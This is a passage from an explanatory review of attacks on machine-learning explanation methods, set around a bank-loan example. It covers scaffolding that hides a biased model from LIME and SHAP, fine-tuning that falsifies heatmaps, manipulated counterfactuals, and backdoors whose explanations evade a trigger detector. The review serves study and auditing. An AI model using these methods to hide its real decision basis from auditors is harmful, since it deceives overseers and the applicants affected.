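The theorem treats the user's task as a hypothesis test. The user sees only the scores and has to decide between two claims about the model near $x$, for example that the output rises with income or that it falls. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models for which the first claim holds, and sensitivity is the same for the second claim. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for complete and linear methods the two can't add up to more than 1, which the user could achieve by ignoring the scores and tossing a coin.

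The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary around $x$, and the baseline must put some weight on values outside the small neighbourhood the user is asking about. One training example outside the neighbourhood can be enough. Second, the model class must include models that behave the same way locally but continue in many different piecewise linear ways, as $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ do. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

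The theorem shows that the scores of a complete and linear method cannot be used to reliably infer the model's behaviour near the input. A positive score does not imply that raising the feature will raise the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the model ignores the feature. The theorem is sometimes misread. Caraker and colleagues, for example, describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

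The theorem also does not apply to every model or every question. If the model is known to be linear, most attribution methods identify its behaviour correctly. If the question is about an infinitesimally small change, the gradient gives the answer. The scores still add up to the total difference from the baseline, which is all that completeness guarantees.

The theorem is also about the worst case. A user who could rule out models like $f_2$, perhaps because the bank has constrained its model never to penalise higher income, might do much better than chance. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often SHAP misleads people about the models that companies train. Bilodeau and colleagues partly addressed this with experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets, and found that complete and linear methods can also fail on average. The theorem of Anders and colleagues is similarly limited,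 because it proves that a manipulated model exists without showing how hard it is to find by training.

The theorem doesn't restrict anyone who can query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model many times on inputs chosen to answer it. Running $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ at 0.9 and 1.1 is enough to tell them apart. This method requires access to the model that makes the decisions, and it answers questions about the function. To separate sex from its proxy, an auditor would have to query the model on an applicant for whom the two differ, and the bank has never had such an applicant.

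## Experiments that alter the input

An applicant or a broker cannot change the bank's model, but they can change its input. Only an explanation-preserving attack can make a wrong decision look well supported, because it changes the decision while keeping the explanation normal-looking. An explanation-changing attack does not change the decision.

### The two objectives

Let $\delta$ be the alteration to the input. An explanation-changing attack solves

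$$\max_{\delta}\; D\bigl(\phi(x),\, \phi(x+\delta)\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \mathrm{class}(x+\delta) = \mathrm{class}(x)$$

$D$ measures how much the explanation has changed, for example by counting how many of the original top $k$ pixels are no longer in the top $k$. $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, so the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$. Dombrowski and colleagues used a variant of this attack that steered the explanation towards a chosen heatmap.

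In an explanation-preserving attack, the attacker picks a wrong class $c$ and a target explanation $m$, and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\log f_c(x+\delta) + \lambda\, \|\phi(x+\delta) - m\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $f_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. The first term falls as the probability of the wrong class rises, the second falls as the explanation approaches the target, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Setting $m = \phi(x)$ keeps the original explanation.

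Attackers usually solve either problem with projected gradient descent (PGD). They compute the gradient of the objective, move every pixel a small step in the direction that improves it, pull back any pixel that has moved by more than $\epsilon$, and repeat this a few hundred times. Most of the experiments below include a comparison with an ordinary attack on predictions, which uses the same procedure without the explanation term.

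Preserving the explanation doesn't always help the attacker. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) points out that an explanation that fitted the right class may not fit the wrong one. If a broker gets a bad application approved and the bank's software still gives "low income" as the main reason, a reviewer may wonder why low income led to an approval. A mismatch can be harder to notice with heatmaps because they show only where the evidence is. A heatmap over a dog supports "wolf" as well as it supports "dog", but it supports "lorry" poorly. The paper argues, without testing this experimentally, that an expert will accept a wrong prediction only if the explanation is ambiguous enough to fit it, while a user with no expertise may accept almost anything.

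### Moving the explanation

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, introduced attacks on explanations and tested them on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image network, classified correctly. They produced heatmaps of pixel importance for each photograph using gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image. One attack lowered the scores of the most important pixels, another moved the heatmap's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third shifted the heatmap towards a chosen region. In one photograph of a lorry, the heatmap moved to a cloud above it, but the network still recognised the lorry.

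For comparison, they also raised or lowered each pixel at random by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. With this noise alone, less than 30 per cent of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for all three explanation methods. The designed attacks displaced considerably more.

The 30 per cent figure overstates how fragile the explanations would look to a viewer. If a bright area of the heatmap stays in place but its brightest pixels swap ranks with their neighbours, the top-1,000 overlap falls sharply even though the heatmap looks much the same. Ghorbani and colleagues report that noise did not substantially change the heatmaps' overall shape, and that movement of the centre of mass best matched visible change. The designed attacks still worked by that measure, though integrated gradients resisted them better than the other two methods did.

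Deliberately altering the input can also change explanations that consist of training examples. Influence functions score each training image by how much it affected the model's output on a test image. For a network that tells roses from sunflowers, on average only 2 of the 5 most influential training images stayed in the top 5 after a one-step alteration to the test image. In one case, the network became more confident in correctly labeling a sunflower, but the most influential images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

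Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility partly to the number of pixels. For a model $S = g(w^{\top}x)$, the alteration $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ changes each gradient score by a proportion of about

$$\epsilon\,\|w\|_1\; \frac{g''(w^{\top}x)}{g'(w^{\top}x)}$$

and $\|w\|_1$, the sum of the absolute weights, tends to grow with the number of inputs. But this proportion is the same for every pixel, so all the scores rise or fall together and their ranking stays exactly as it was. To change the ranking, an attacker needs a model in which different features dominate in different places, like the bank's $\max(x_1, x_2)$. The experiments fit the general idea better than the formula does, since the much smaller images of the CIFAR-10 dataset were harder to attack. A loan form with five fields should give an attacker less room still.

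### Heatmaps in vision-language models

In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) tried an attack that changes explanations on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP turns an image and each candidate caption into vectors and chooses the caption whose vector is closest to the image's. It also produces a vector for each patch of the image. Comparing these patch vectors with the vector for a word such as "bench" gives a heatmap of where the bench seems to be.

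Babadi and Karimipour's attack, X-Shift, pulls some image patches towards an unrelated word such as "ground" and pushes the rest away from it. Another term keeps the whole image closest to "bench". Two more terms make the unrelated word dominate within each patch and keep the heatmap concentrated. They call the access "grey-box", but the attack follows gradients through the model, which in practice requires its weights. CLIP's weights are public, so this requirement is easy to meet.

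They tested three sizes of CLIP on photographs from ImageNet, Flickr30k and MS-COCO. They measured the effect by dividing the number of top patches common to both heatmaps by the number in either, so 1 means no change. The results ranged from 0.45 to 0.87, which means that roughly 62 to 93 per cent of the top patches stayed in place by the top-$k$ overlap used earlier. The effect was largest on ImageNet and quite small on Flickr30k. Images altered for one CLIP model had less effect on the others, where the results ranged from 0.59 to 0.86.

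This evidence does not fully support the paper's conclusion that attackers can manipulate these explanations arbitrarily. The paper defines the overlap using the heatmap for the target word, but a user who wanted to understand the prediction "bench" would look at the heatmap for "bench". The main evidence that predictions held is that no caption's probability moved by more than about 0.004. But ordinary attacks that changed the label moved the probabilities by only 0.0014 to 0.0061, so a small shift is little evidence that the label stayed the same. Babadi and Karimipour report checking the label directly in two cases, and it was unchanged in both.

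The paper's test of the attack's components is also puzzling. With only the terms meant to protect the prediction, the overlap fell to 0.72, compared with 0.79 for the full attack. The heatmap therefore moved more without the term designed to move it, but the text describes the opposite result.

CLIP's heatmap can also diverge from its prediction for a simpler reason. The prediction uses the vector for the whole image, while the heatmap uses the vectors for the patches. Even on an unaltered photograph, the heatmap is therefore only indirect evidence of how the model chose its caption.

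### An attack that needs only outputs

Another explanation-changing attack works without gradients. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, assume that the attacker can submit images and see the predictions and explanations that come back. For a photograph of a dog, the attacker finds the model's second choice, say "cat", and picks a picture that the model very confidently calls a cat. The attacker then gets the explanation for the cat picture, takes its highest-scoring pixels and blends them faintly into the same positions in the dog picture:

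$$\hat{x}_i = (1-\alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\,\bar{x}_i$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the cat picture and $\alpha$ is between 0.03 and 0.15. All the other pixels stay as they were. There is no search, so a single pass is enough.

On ImageNet photographs, this changed the explanations more than random noise of the same strength did, and it worked better on a vision transformer than on a ResNet. But it gives the attacker less control than a gradient-based attack. The method changes the explanation but doesn't steer it toward a chosen result. It also doesn't ensure that the model keeps its original prediction, which stays the same only if the blend is faint enough.

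### Changing the prediction under a normal-looking heatmap

Ordinary attacks on predictions often disturb the heatmap, and some researchers had proposed using this to detect them. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker can change the prediction without disturbing the heatmap. The paper's attack, ADV², was the first full demonstration of the explanation-preserving design.

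They assumed complete access to the classifier and the explainer, and attacked four kinds of explainer:

- plain gradients;
- class activation mapping, a relative of Grad-CAM;
- MASK, which searches for a small region whose replacement with noise lowers the model's confidence;
- RTS, a separate network trained to draw the heatmap in one pass.

Each explainer needed its own version of the attack. The version for gradients smoothed ReLU during the search, much as Dombrowski and colleagues did. MASK runs a search for every image, so the attack on it alternated between updating the image and updating an estimate of the heatmap that MASK would find. Running an ordinary attack for about the first 400 steps before adding the explanation term also helped.

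The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, with a random wrong class as the target for each photograph. ADV² made the networks predict the target class in 96 to 100 per cent of trials, with an average confidence of at least 0.98. The new heatmaps overlapped the originals by more than 0.5 for every explainer, on the same scale as the CLIP results. On ResNet-50, the overlap was 0.65 for MASK and 0.93 for RTS, compared with 0.21 and 0.29 after an ordinary attack. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as plausible, which is fairly lenient because two regions of equal size can reach 0.5 when a third of each lies outside the other.

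RTS's result is less surprising because, once trained, RTS produces its heatmap from the image without using the classifier. The attacker therefore just has to fool two networks with the same image.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the attack on a competition-winning classifier that sorts skin lesions into seven categories, where the overlap exceeded 0.62 for all four explainers. A dermatologist who checked that the heatmap covered the lesion would have had no warning that the diagnosis had changed.

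A further experiment tested how loosely explanations are tied to predictions by using a random rectangle or circle as the target heatmap and a random wrong class as the target prediction. The attack still reached the wrong class in at least 99 per cent of trials on ResNet-50. With class activation mapping, the resulting heatmap differed from the random shape by an average of 0.04 per pixel and from the original heatmap by 0.50. Gradient heatmaps were harder to steer, with differences of 0.10 and 0.16 respectively.

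Their explanation for this resistance uses integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline input. If the output for a class changes by some amount, the scores must change by at least that amount in total. This doesn't constrain an attacker much, because a total change of 1 spread over the roughly 150,000 colour values of a photograph is invisible. The limit also disappears if the software explains whichever class the model currently predicts, as it often does, because the scores for a confident "dog" prediction and a confident "cat" prediction can have the same total.

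Attacks that preserved one explainer's heatmap rarely preserved another's. Images built to fool the gradient explainer changed the class activation map by 0.24 on average, about as much as images from an ordinary attack (0.22). A reviewer who ran a second explainer that the attacker hadn't planned for would often have seen something odd.

### TSEF and time-series classifiers

Recordings such as heart traces are a harder target for this design, because a reviewer expects the explanation to pick out one short stretch. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack for this case called TSEF. Like ADV², it assumes the attacker knows the classifier and the explainer completely and can compute gradients through both.

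They begin with a theorem about why ordinary attacks scatter the explanation. One step of an ordinary attack changes every value in the series by the full allowance, $\delta = -\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the classification loss. Let $\Omega$ be the short window that the explanation should highlight, $d$ the number of values in the series, and $A_i$ the score of value $i$. The theorem assumes that:

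- for at least a fraction $\eta$ of the values outside the window, the slope of $A_i$ in the direction of the step averages at least $\gamma$ in size;
- the curvature of $A_i$ in that direction is at most $L$;
- the scores of these values averaged at most $\beta_0$ in size before the attack.

Each of these scores is then at least $\gamma\epsilon - \beta_0 - L\epsilon^2/2$ in size after the step, on average. For $\epsilon$ between $4\beta_0/\gamma$ and $\gamma/2L$, this is at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$. Adding up the scores outside the window gives

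$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i \notin \Omega} |A_i(x+\delta)|\Bigr] \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\gamma\,\epsilon\,(d - |\Omega|)$$

The total score outside the window grows with the length of the series. Suppose a series has 400 values and a window of 20. If each value in the window scores 1 and each of the other 380 scores 0.05, the values outside the window add up to 19, almost as much as the window's 20.

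The theorem depends mostly on its first assumption, which is more or less that scores outside the window react to a change made everywhere at once. It also covers only a single step by an attacker who ignores the explanation. The theorem is a good reason to restrict where the changes go, but it doesn't prove that an unrestricted joint attack must fail.

TSEF chooses separately where to alter the series and how. It first learns a mask $M_t$ over the series, searching for stretches whose removal would bring both the wrong class and the reference explanation closer. Penalties keep the mask small and connected. It then takes the Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ of the selected part, which splits it into slow and fast waves, and multiplies the strength of each wave by a number between 0 and 2. These numbers form the filter $M_f$. The altered series is

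$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\bigl(\mathcal{F}(M_t \odot x) \odot M_f\bigr) + (1 - M_t) \odot x$$

where $\odot$ multiplies value by value. The result is a change in the trend or rhythm of one part of the recording, where an ordinary attack would leave small unrelated changes everywhere.

Wang and colleagues used six datasets. For the first four, they knew which part of the series determines the class and used it as the reference explanation. For the other two, they used the top 10 per cent of the explainer's own scores before the attack.

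| Dataset | What the series contains | Length × channels |
|---|---|---|
| LowVar | Artificial noise with one low-variance stretch, whose average level and channel set the class | 200 × 2 |
| SeqComb-UV | Artificial noise with two rising or falling stretches | 200 × 1 |
| SeqComb-MV | The same, spread across channels | 200 × 4 |
| ECG | Heartbeats, normal or with a conduction fault | 360 × 1 |
| PAM | Body-worn sensors during everyday activities | 600 × 17 |
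| Epilepsy | One-second brain recordings, seizure or no seizure | 178 × 1 |

The next table shows results for a transformer classifier with TIMEX++, an explainer designed to highlight coherent patterns. The first number in each cell is the share of attacks that made the classifier predict the chosen wrong class. The second is how closely the explanation matches the reference, measured as the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). The AUPRC is 1 if every value in the reference scores higher than every value outside it.

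| Dataset | Random noise | Ordinary attack (PGD) | ADV² | TSEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar | 0.014 / 0.786 | 0.846 / 0.258 | 0.795 / 0.617 | 0.848 / 0.845 |
| SeqComb-UV | 0.027 / 0.471 | 0.502 / 0.465 | 0.468 / 0.533 | 0.568 / 0.577 |
| SeqComb-MV | 0.090 / 0.452 | 0.745 / 0.484 | 0.735 / 0.630 | 0.789 / 0.661 |
| ECG | 0.093 / 0.636 | 0.946 / 0.639 | 0.935 / 0.705 | 0.951 / 0.713 |
| PAM | – | 0.597 / 0.696 | 0.585 / 0.820 | 0.614 / 0.876 |
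| Epilepsy | – | 0.191 / 0.658 | 0.190 / 0.837 | 0.199 / 0.912 |

LowVar is the clearest case. TSEF changes the prediction as often as the ordinary attack does, but the explanation still highlights the correct part of the input, whereas the ordinary attack ruins it.

On the next three datasets, the ordinary attack did not scatter the explanation much. Random noise rarely changes the prediction, so alignment under noise shows roughly how the explainer behaves on an almost normal series. On ECG, alignment is 0.636 under random noise and 0.639 after the ordinary attack. TSEF raises it to 0.713, hardly better than ADV² at 0.705. An auditor who relied on the ECG explanations to reveal tampering might have missed the ordinary attack too.

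TSEF's alignment is also higher than that of noise on all four datasets with both figures. Alignment there is measured against the true pattern, so the attack made the explanations look better than those for nearly untouched data. Wang and colleagues tested preservation more directly on LowVar by using the original explanation as the target. TSEF reached a success rate of 0.884 and an alignment of 0.834, compared with 0.857 and 0.254 for the ordinary attack.

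The Epilepsy result needs more caution because the attack, which tried to turn seizures into non-seizures, failed about four times in five. Noise almost never succeeded but still has an alignment score, so the alignment figures evidently average over all attacked series, including failures. The 0.912 therefore comes mostly from recordings that the classifier still labelled correctly. For all six datasets, an auditor most needs the share of series with both a wrong prediction and a normal explanation, which the two separate averages don't give.

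Removing either component reduced success on SeqComb-MV, from 0.789 to 0.491 without the mask and to 0.678 without the frequency filter. Integrated gradients was harder to control than TIMEX++, but still reached an alignment of 0.545 on LowVar, compared with 0.191 after an ordinary attack.

The alterations could move each value by up to 10 per cent of the range of the series. On a heart trace with a range of 1 millivolt, that is 0.1 millivolts, or one small square on standard ECG paper, which a cardiologist might well notice.

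### Whether the explanation is false

An explanation that changes when the input is altered can still be accurate, because the network's computation may have changed too. Ghorbani and colleagues say that in their own results the gradient correctly gives the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, and that the two maps differ because the network itself is fragile. Similarly, if the network responds to the faint cat pixels in Pesce and colleagues' work, an explanation that highlights them is accurate.

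An explanation that stays the same when the input is altered can also be true. Suppose the bank's score is 3 × income − 2 × debt and it approves anyone above zero. An applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 1.6 scores −0.2. If a broker overstates the income by 0.1, the score rises to 0.1 and the bank approves the loan. The gradient is (3, −2) in both cases and describes the model correctly. Only the income on the application form is false, and no explanation of the model could reveal that.

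TSEF may sometimes work in the same way. If its edits fall inside the window that the explanation highlights, that window did cause the new prediction. An evaluator could check this by restoring the original values in the highlighted window and running the classifier again. If the original prediction came back, the explanation had located the cause correctly. Wang and colleagues measured whether the explanation matched the reference, which doesn't answer this question. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of explainers is better evidence that an explanation leaves something out. If one explainer's heatmap looks normal while another's is clearly disturbed, the normal-looking one is at best a partial account.

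Either way, a reviewer who takes a normal-looking explanation as a sign that the decision is sound can be wrong.

### Who could carry out these attacks

In all of these experiments, the researchers wrote exact values into a digital file. They did not print an altered photograph and photograph it again, or pass an altered signal through a sensor. Small alterations might be lost in either process. This matters less for a loan application, which is already digital.

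The explanation-preserving attacks also depend on detailed knowledge of the system. When Wang and colleagues built altered series against one classifier and explainer and tested them on a separately trained pair, about two thirds of the series still changed the prediction, but the alignment on LowVar fell to between 0.36 and 0.42. TSEF also requires a differentiable explainer, so it cannot attack LIME or KernelSHAP directly. Pesce and colleagues show that an outsider can disturb explanations using only the system's outputs, but this is much easier than preserving an explanation while changing the prediction.

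The bank's own staff and suppliers are the most likely to have complete access. They may not need to alter any inputs, since they could change the model itself or train it to respond to a hidden trigger.

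## Experiments that alter the model or the reference data

An attacker who alters inputs has to repeat the work for every application. The bank's staff, or a contractor who trains its model, can change the model once and mislead everyone who later asks for an explanation. They can also leave the model unchanged and choose the records that SHAP compares an applicant with.

### A harmless model for artificial inputs

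A model's owner can exploit the off-data queries that LIME and KernelSHAP make. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, considered an owner who wants to use a biased model but has to let customers and regulators query it. Their method, which they call scaffolding, combines the biased model $f$ with a harmless model $\psi$ and a detector that guesses whether an input is a real case:

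$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if the detector judges } x \text{ to be real} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. It was trained to tell original records from copies altered in the same way as the explainer alters them. The copies for LIME had random noise added to every field. The copies for SHAP had a random set of fields replaced with values from ten typical records.

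In the bank's case, $f$ could refuse everyone from the ten listed postcodes, and $\psi$ could refuse everyone with a low income. The model would use $f$ for real applicants and $\psi$ for LIME's altered copies, so LIME would give income as the reason for refusals that were based on postcode.

Slack and colleagues tested this on three datasets, with biased models that each used only one sensitive feature. COMPAS has records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, and the biased model used race. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 places in the United States, and the biased model used their racial make-up. German Credit has 1,000 loan applicants, and the biased model used gender. The harmless model used an invented random feature for the first two datasets, and loan payments as a share of income for German Credit. The table gives results for the 10 per cent of records kept for testing.

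| Dataset | Explainer | Sensitive feature displaced from first place | Same decision as the biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | LIME | 100% | 100% |
| COMPAS | SHAP | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | LIME | 100% | 100% |
| Communities and Crime | SHAP | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | LIME | 91% | 100% |
| German Credit | SHAP | 85% | 80% |

The attack on LIME works almost perfectly. For one COMPAS defendant, it changed the coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0 and the coefficient for the invented feature from 0 to 0.42.

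The SHAP results are weaker than the displacement figures suggest. On Communities and Crime, SHAP never ranked race first, but the combined model disagreed with the biased one on a quarter of real communities. They disagree when the detector mistakes a real case for an artificial one. If the harmless model agrees with the biased one half the time by chance, the detector must have sent about half of the real communities to the harmless model. In that case, the explanation that named the harmless feature was partly true, and the owner got a much less biased model than they wanted.

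SHAP is also harder to fool than LIME because its scores must add up to the full difference in output from the reference data. Suppose the detector is perfect, so that every mixture of the applicant with a reference record goes to $\psi$ and only the applicant's complete record goes to $f$. With $d$ features, the Shapley formula then gives

$$\phi_i(e) = \phi_i(\psi) + \frac{f(x) - \psi(x)}{d}$$

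If the two models disagree about the applicant, SHAP divides the difference between their outputs equally among all the features. With ten features and a difference of 1, race gets an attribution of 0.1, even though race alone determined the decision. LIME can hide race completely because the real record is only one point among many in its regression.

Slack and colleagues also tried a harmless model that combined two invented features. SHAP split the credit between them, so each was less likely to outrank race. Race dropped from first place in only 67 per cent of the SHAP explanations for COMPAS and 71 per cent for Communities and Crime.

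The detector does not have to be perfect. Its accuracy is given as an F1 score, which is 1 if it catches every artificial input and raises no false alarms. On COMPAS, LIME became very vulnerable once the score passed about 0.8. SHAP started to become vulnerable at about 0.45, but the change was more gradual, and hiding race completely from its explanations required a very accurate detector. A high score is easy to reach against LIME because LIME adds noise that can turn a yes/no field into a value such as 0.37. SHAP's mixtures contain only values from existing records or cluster averages, so some of them look like real people's records.

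The attack still worked after changes to the explainers' settings, such as the width of LIME's neighbourhood or the number of typical records in SHAP's reference set. However, models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and models built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME.

A stability test would not help an auditor because, with an accurate detector, LIME describes the same simple, harmless model for every applicant, so its explanations barely change. A better test is to change only the postcode on a real application. If the edited application still looks real, the biased model processes it and the decision changes. The obvious fix for LIME and SHAP is therefore to make their queries more realistic.

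### Fine-tuning a model to mislead on every image

Scaffolding does not work against gradients or Grad-CAM, which use only the real input. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, attacked such methods by training an existing image network further with an extra term in its objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_F$$

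$\mathcal{L}_C$ is the usual classification error, and $\mathcal{L}_F$ measures how far the explanations are from what the attacker wants. In "location" fooling, the attacker wants every heatmap to highlight the same region, such as the border of the picture. "Top-$k$" fooling lowers the scores of the pixels that mattered most to the original network, and "centre-mass" fooling moves the heatmap's centre as far as possible from its original position.

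Heo and colleagues fine-tuned three networks on ImageNet and tested them on 10,000 images not used for training. The table shows how often each manipulation fooled the explanation method it targeted, either Grad-CAM or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit back through the network layer by layer.

| Manipulation | Target | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
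| Location | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Location | LRP | 87.5% | 83.2% | 26.6% |
| Top-$k$ | Grad-CAM | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Top-$k$ | LRP | 96.3% | 61.5% | 53.8% |
| Centre-mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |
| Centre-mass | LRP | 99.9% | 63.3% | 51.9% |

These rates depend on thresholds that the researchers set, so they are better for comparing rows than as absolute figures. The share of images for which the network's first guess was right fell only slightly, by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

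A fourth manipulation tried to swap the explanations of two classes. In composite pictures of elephants and fire engines, the heatmap for "elephant" was supposed to highlight the fire engine, and vice versa. The swap worked on about 95 per cent of pictures for VGG19 when LRP was the target, but it almost never worked for DenseNet121 with either target.

The manipulation sometimes affected explanation methods it did not target. When location fooling targeted LRP, it also fooled gradient maps on 67 to 88 per cent of images, but Grad-CAM on only 1 to 42 per cent. When it targeted Grad-CAM, it fooled LRP on less than 6 per cent of images. A second explanation method can therefore reveal the manipulation, but it is hard to predict which one will.

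Changing a network's weights can change how it decides, so a new explanation might be correct. Heo and colleagues checked this for one manipulated network, a DenseNet121 with top-$k$ fooling of Grad-CAM. They perturbed parts of each image in the order a heatmap ranked them and recorded how the output changed, much as in a deletion curve. The original network's heatmaps ranked the parts almost equally well for both networks, so the manipulated network still relied on much the same parts of the image. The manipulated network's own heatmaps did worse than a random order. This is strong evidence that those explanations were false, though it covers only one combination of network and manipulation.

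Adding random noise to the weights did not expose the manipulation, and training a network to resist adversarial inputs did not prevent it. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. To get convincingly false SmoothGrad maps from VGG19, the researchers had to accept a drop of about 10 percentage points in top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five top-ranked predictions.

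Heo and colleagues also give an example closer to the bank's, a network that predicted income from census records. Race and sex had high LRP scores at first. After location fooling, those scores were much lower and the accuracy was essentially unchanged. Anders and colleagues' theorem explains why a model's owner has so much freedom to manipulate explanations this way, but Heo and colleagues showed that ordinary fine-tuning finds such models.

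### Counterfactual explanations with a hidden short cut

Some lenders may prefer a counterfactual explanation, which tells a refused applicant what change would have led to approval, such as 3,000 more in income. Auditors can also use these explanations to test for unfairness by comparing the size of the changes required for men and women.

Common methods search for a nearby approved record $x'$ by minimising

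$$\lambda\,(f(x') - 1)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term rewards approval and the second penalises distance from the applicant's record $x$. The search starts at $x$ and keeps taking small steps that improve the result until none does, so it can stop at a distant solution when a closer one exists.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained neural networks together with a small change $\delta$ to the input. When the search for counterfactual explanations starts from real records, it finds changes that would lead to approval and are equally demanding for both groups. If someone first adds $\delta$ to the favoured group's records, the search finds much easier changes for that group. In one illustration, $\delta$ amounts to half a year of a man's age. A bank could make that adjustment for men before generating the letters that explain its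 decisions, while an auditor using the unadjusted records would find equal treatment.

The largest effect was on Communities and Crime, where the favourable outcome is a prediction of low violent crime. With a standard search method by Wachter and colleagues, the average distance to that outcome was 35.7 for mostly black communities and 35.3 for the others. Adding $\delta$ cut the distance for the others to 1.8, a twentyfold reduction. Three other search methods cut it by factors of 2.3 to 4.5. On German Credit, all four methods cut the distance by a factor of about two. The manipulated networks were at most 3.3 points less accurate than a normal network.

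The disguise worked better in some tests than in others. With the DiCE method, mostly black communities still had to change about 16 per cent more than the others, which an auditor might notice. The paper's German Credit results for a method guided by typical examples are inconsistent, with average distances of 10.5 for women and 14.0 for men but a gap of only 0.06.

The bank's explanation to a woman in this scheme can be true, since the listed changes would get her the loan, but it misleadingly suggests that men need to change just as much. Unlike scaffolding, this attack makes explanations unstable, because a small change to the record alters them greatly. A stability test could reveal the attack, but only if the tester tried a change close to $\delta$. With the 99 features of Communities and Crime, a few random changes could easily miss it.

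Randomness is more useful inside the search itself. When the search started from a noisy copy of the record, Slack and colleagues could train the network to give at most a 1.2-fold advantage, and its accuracy fell to 75 per cent.

### Backdoors that also control the explanation

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains a model to show only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a contractor could train the bank's model to approve any application for an amount that ends in 37. Explanations can expose an ordinary backdoor because they tend to highlight the trigger.

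Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, trained the backdoor and a misleading explanation into the model together. They fine-tuned a network on a mixture of normal images and images with the trigger, using the loss

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}(x, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{dsim}\bigl(h(x),\, r_x\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the classification error, $h(x)$ is the explanation, $r_x$ is the explanation that the attacker wants for this image, and dsim measures the difference between them. For normal images, $y$ is the correct label and $r_x$ is the original network's explanation, so the model looks untouched. The attacker's choices of $y$ and $r_x$ for images with the trigger give three forms of the attack:

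- **Fooling:** the prediction stays correct, but the explanation changes to a pattern that the attacker chose.
- **Red herring:** the prediction changes, and the explanation points to something irrelevant.
- **Full disguise:** the prediction changes, and the explanation stays the same as for the image without the trigger.

They tested all three forms on the small images of CIFAR-10, using a network that was 91.9 per cent accurate. The trigger was a white square with a black border that covered 1.6 per cent of the image. Accuracy on normal images stayed between 91 and 92 per cent in all three single-trigger tests.

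In the fooling attack, the trigger made the heatmap show a square. Accuracy on images with the trigger fell to about 89 per cent for Grad-CAM and 82 per cent for gradients. One network could also have four triggers, each producing a different shape in the heatmap. In the red-herring and full-disguise attacks, the trigger made the network predict "automobile" for at least 99.6 per cent of images from other classes.

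Full disguise gives the clearest case of a false explanation in these experiments. Adding the white square to a picture of a dog changes the model's prediction to "automobile", and removing it changes the prediction back to "dog". The square is therefore necessary for the "automobile" prediction, but the heatmap highlights the dog's head.

This defeated SentiNet, a security tool that uses Grad-CAM to find triggers. SentiNet cuts out the region the heatmap highlights, pastes it onto clean images and checks whether the model's predictions change. With an ordinary backdoor, the region it cut out covered much of the trigger, and a classifier trained on its measurements could distinguish images with the trigger from those without it with at least 97 per cent accuracy. With full disguise, the region almost never included the trigger, and the best accuracy was 66.4 per cent, compared with 50 per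 cent for guessing.

Noppel and colleagues used a red herring against a detector of malicious Android apps, because full disguise would have made little sense there: the explanation would have listed malicious features next to a verdict of "harmless". The trigger was a set of ten web addresses, which an attacker can add to an app without affecting how it runs. The detector classified every malicious app with the trigger as harmless, and the top ten features in the explanation were almost always the ten common harmless features that the attackers had chosen.

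On normal apps, the detector's F1 score fell only slightly, from 0.679 to 0.672, but its precision, the share of flagged apps that were malicious, fell from 0.66 to 0.57. A buyer would accept the replacement if they compared only F1 scores, but might question it if they also looked at false alarms.

The disguise generally worked only against the explanation method the attacker had targeted in training, with some carry-over between Grad-CAM and relevance propagation. An attacker could include several methods in the loss, but Noppel and colleagues did not test this. They also found that their backdoors changed the network's weights more than ordinary backdoors do, which might help someone with the original weights detect the backdoor.

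Baniecki and Biecek describe earlier work by Viering and colleagues, who changed a network's weights to falsify its Grad-CAM maps and proposed a trigger that would restore the original explanations. The network's owner could use such a trigger to keep the real explanations for internal use.

### Choosing whom SHAP compares an applicant with

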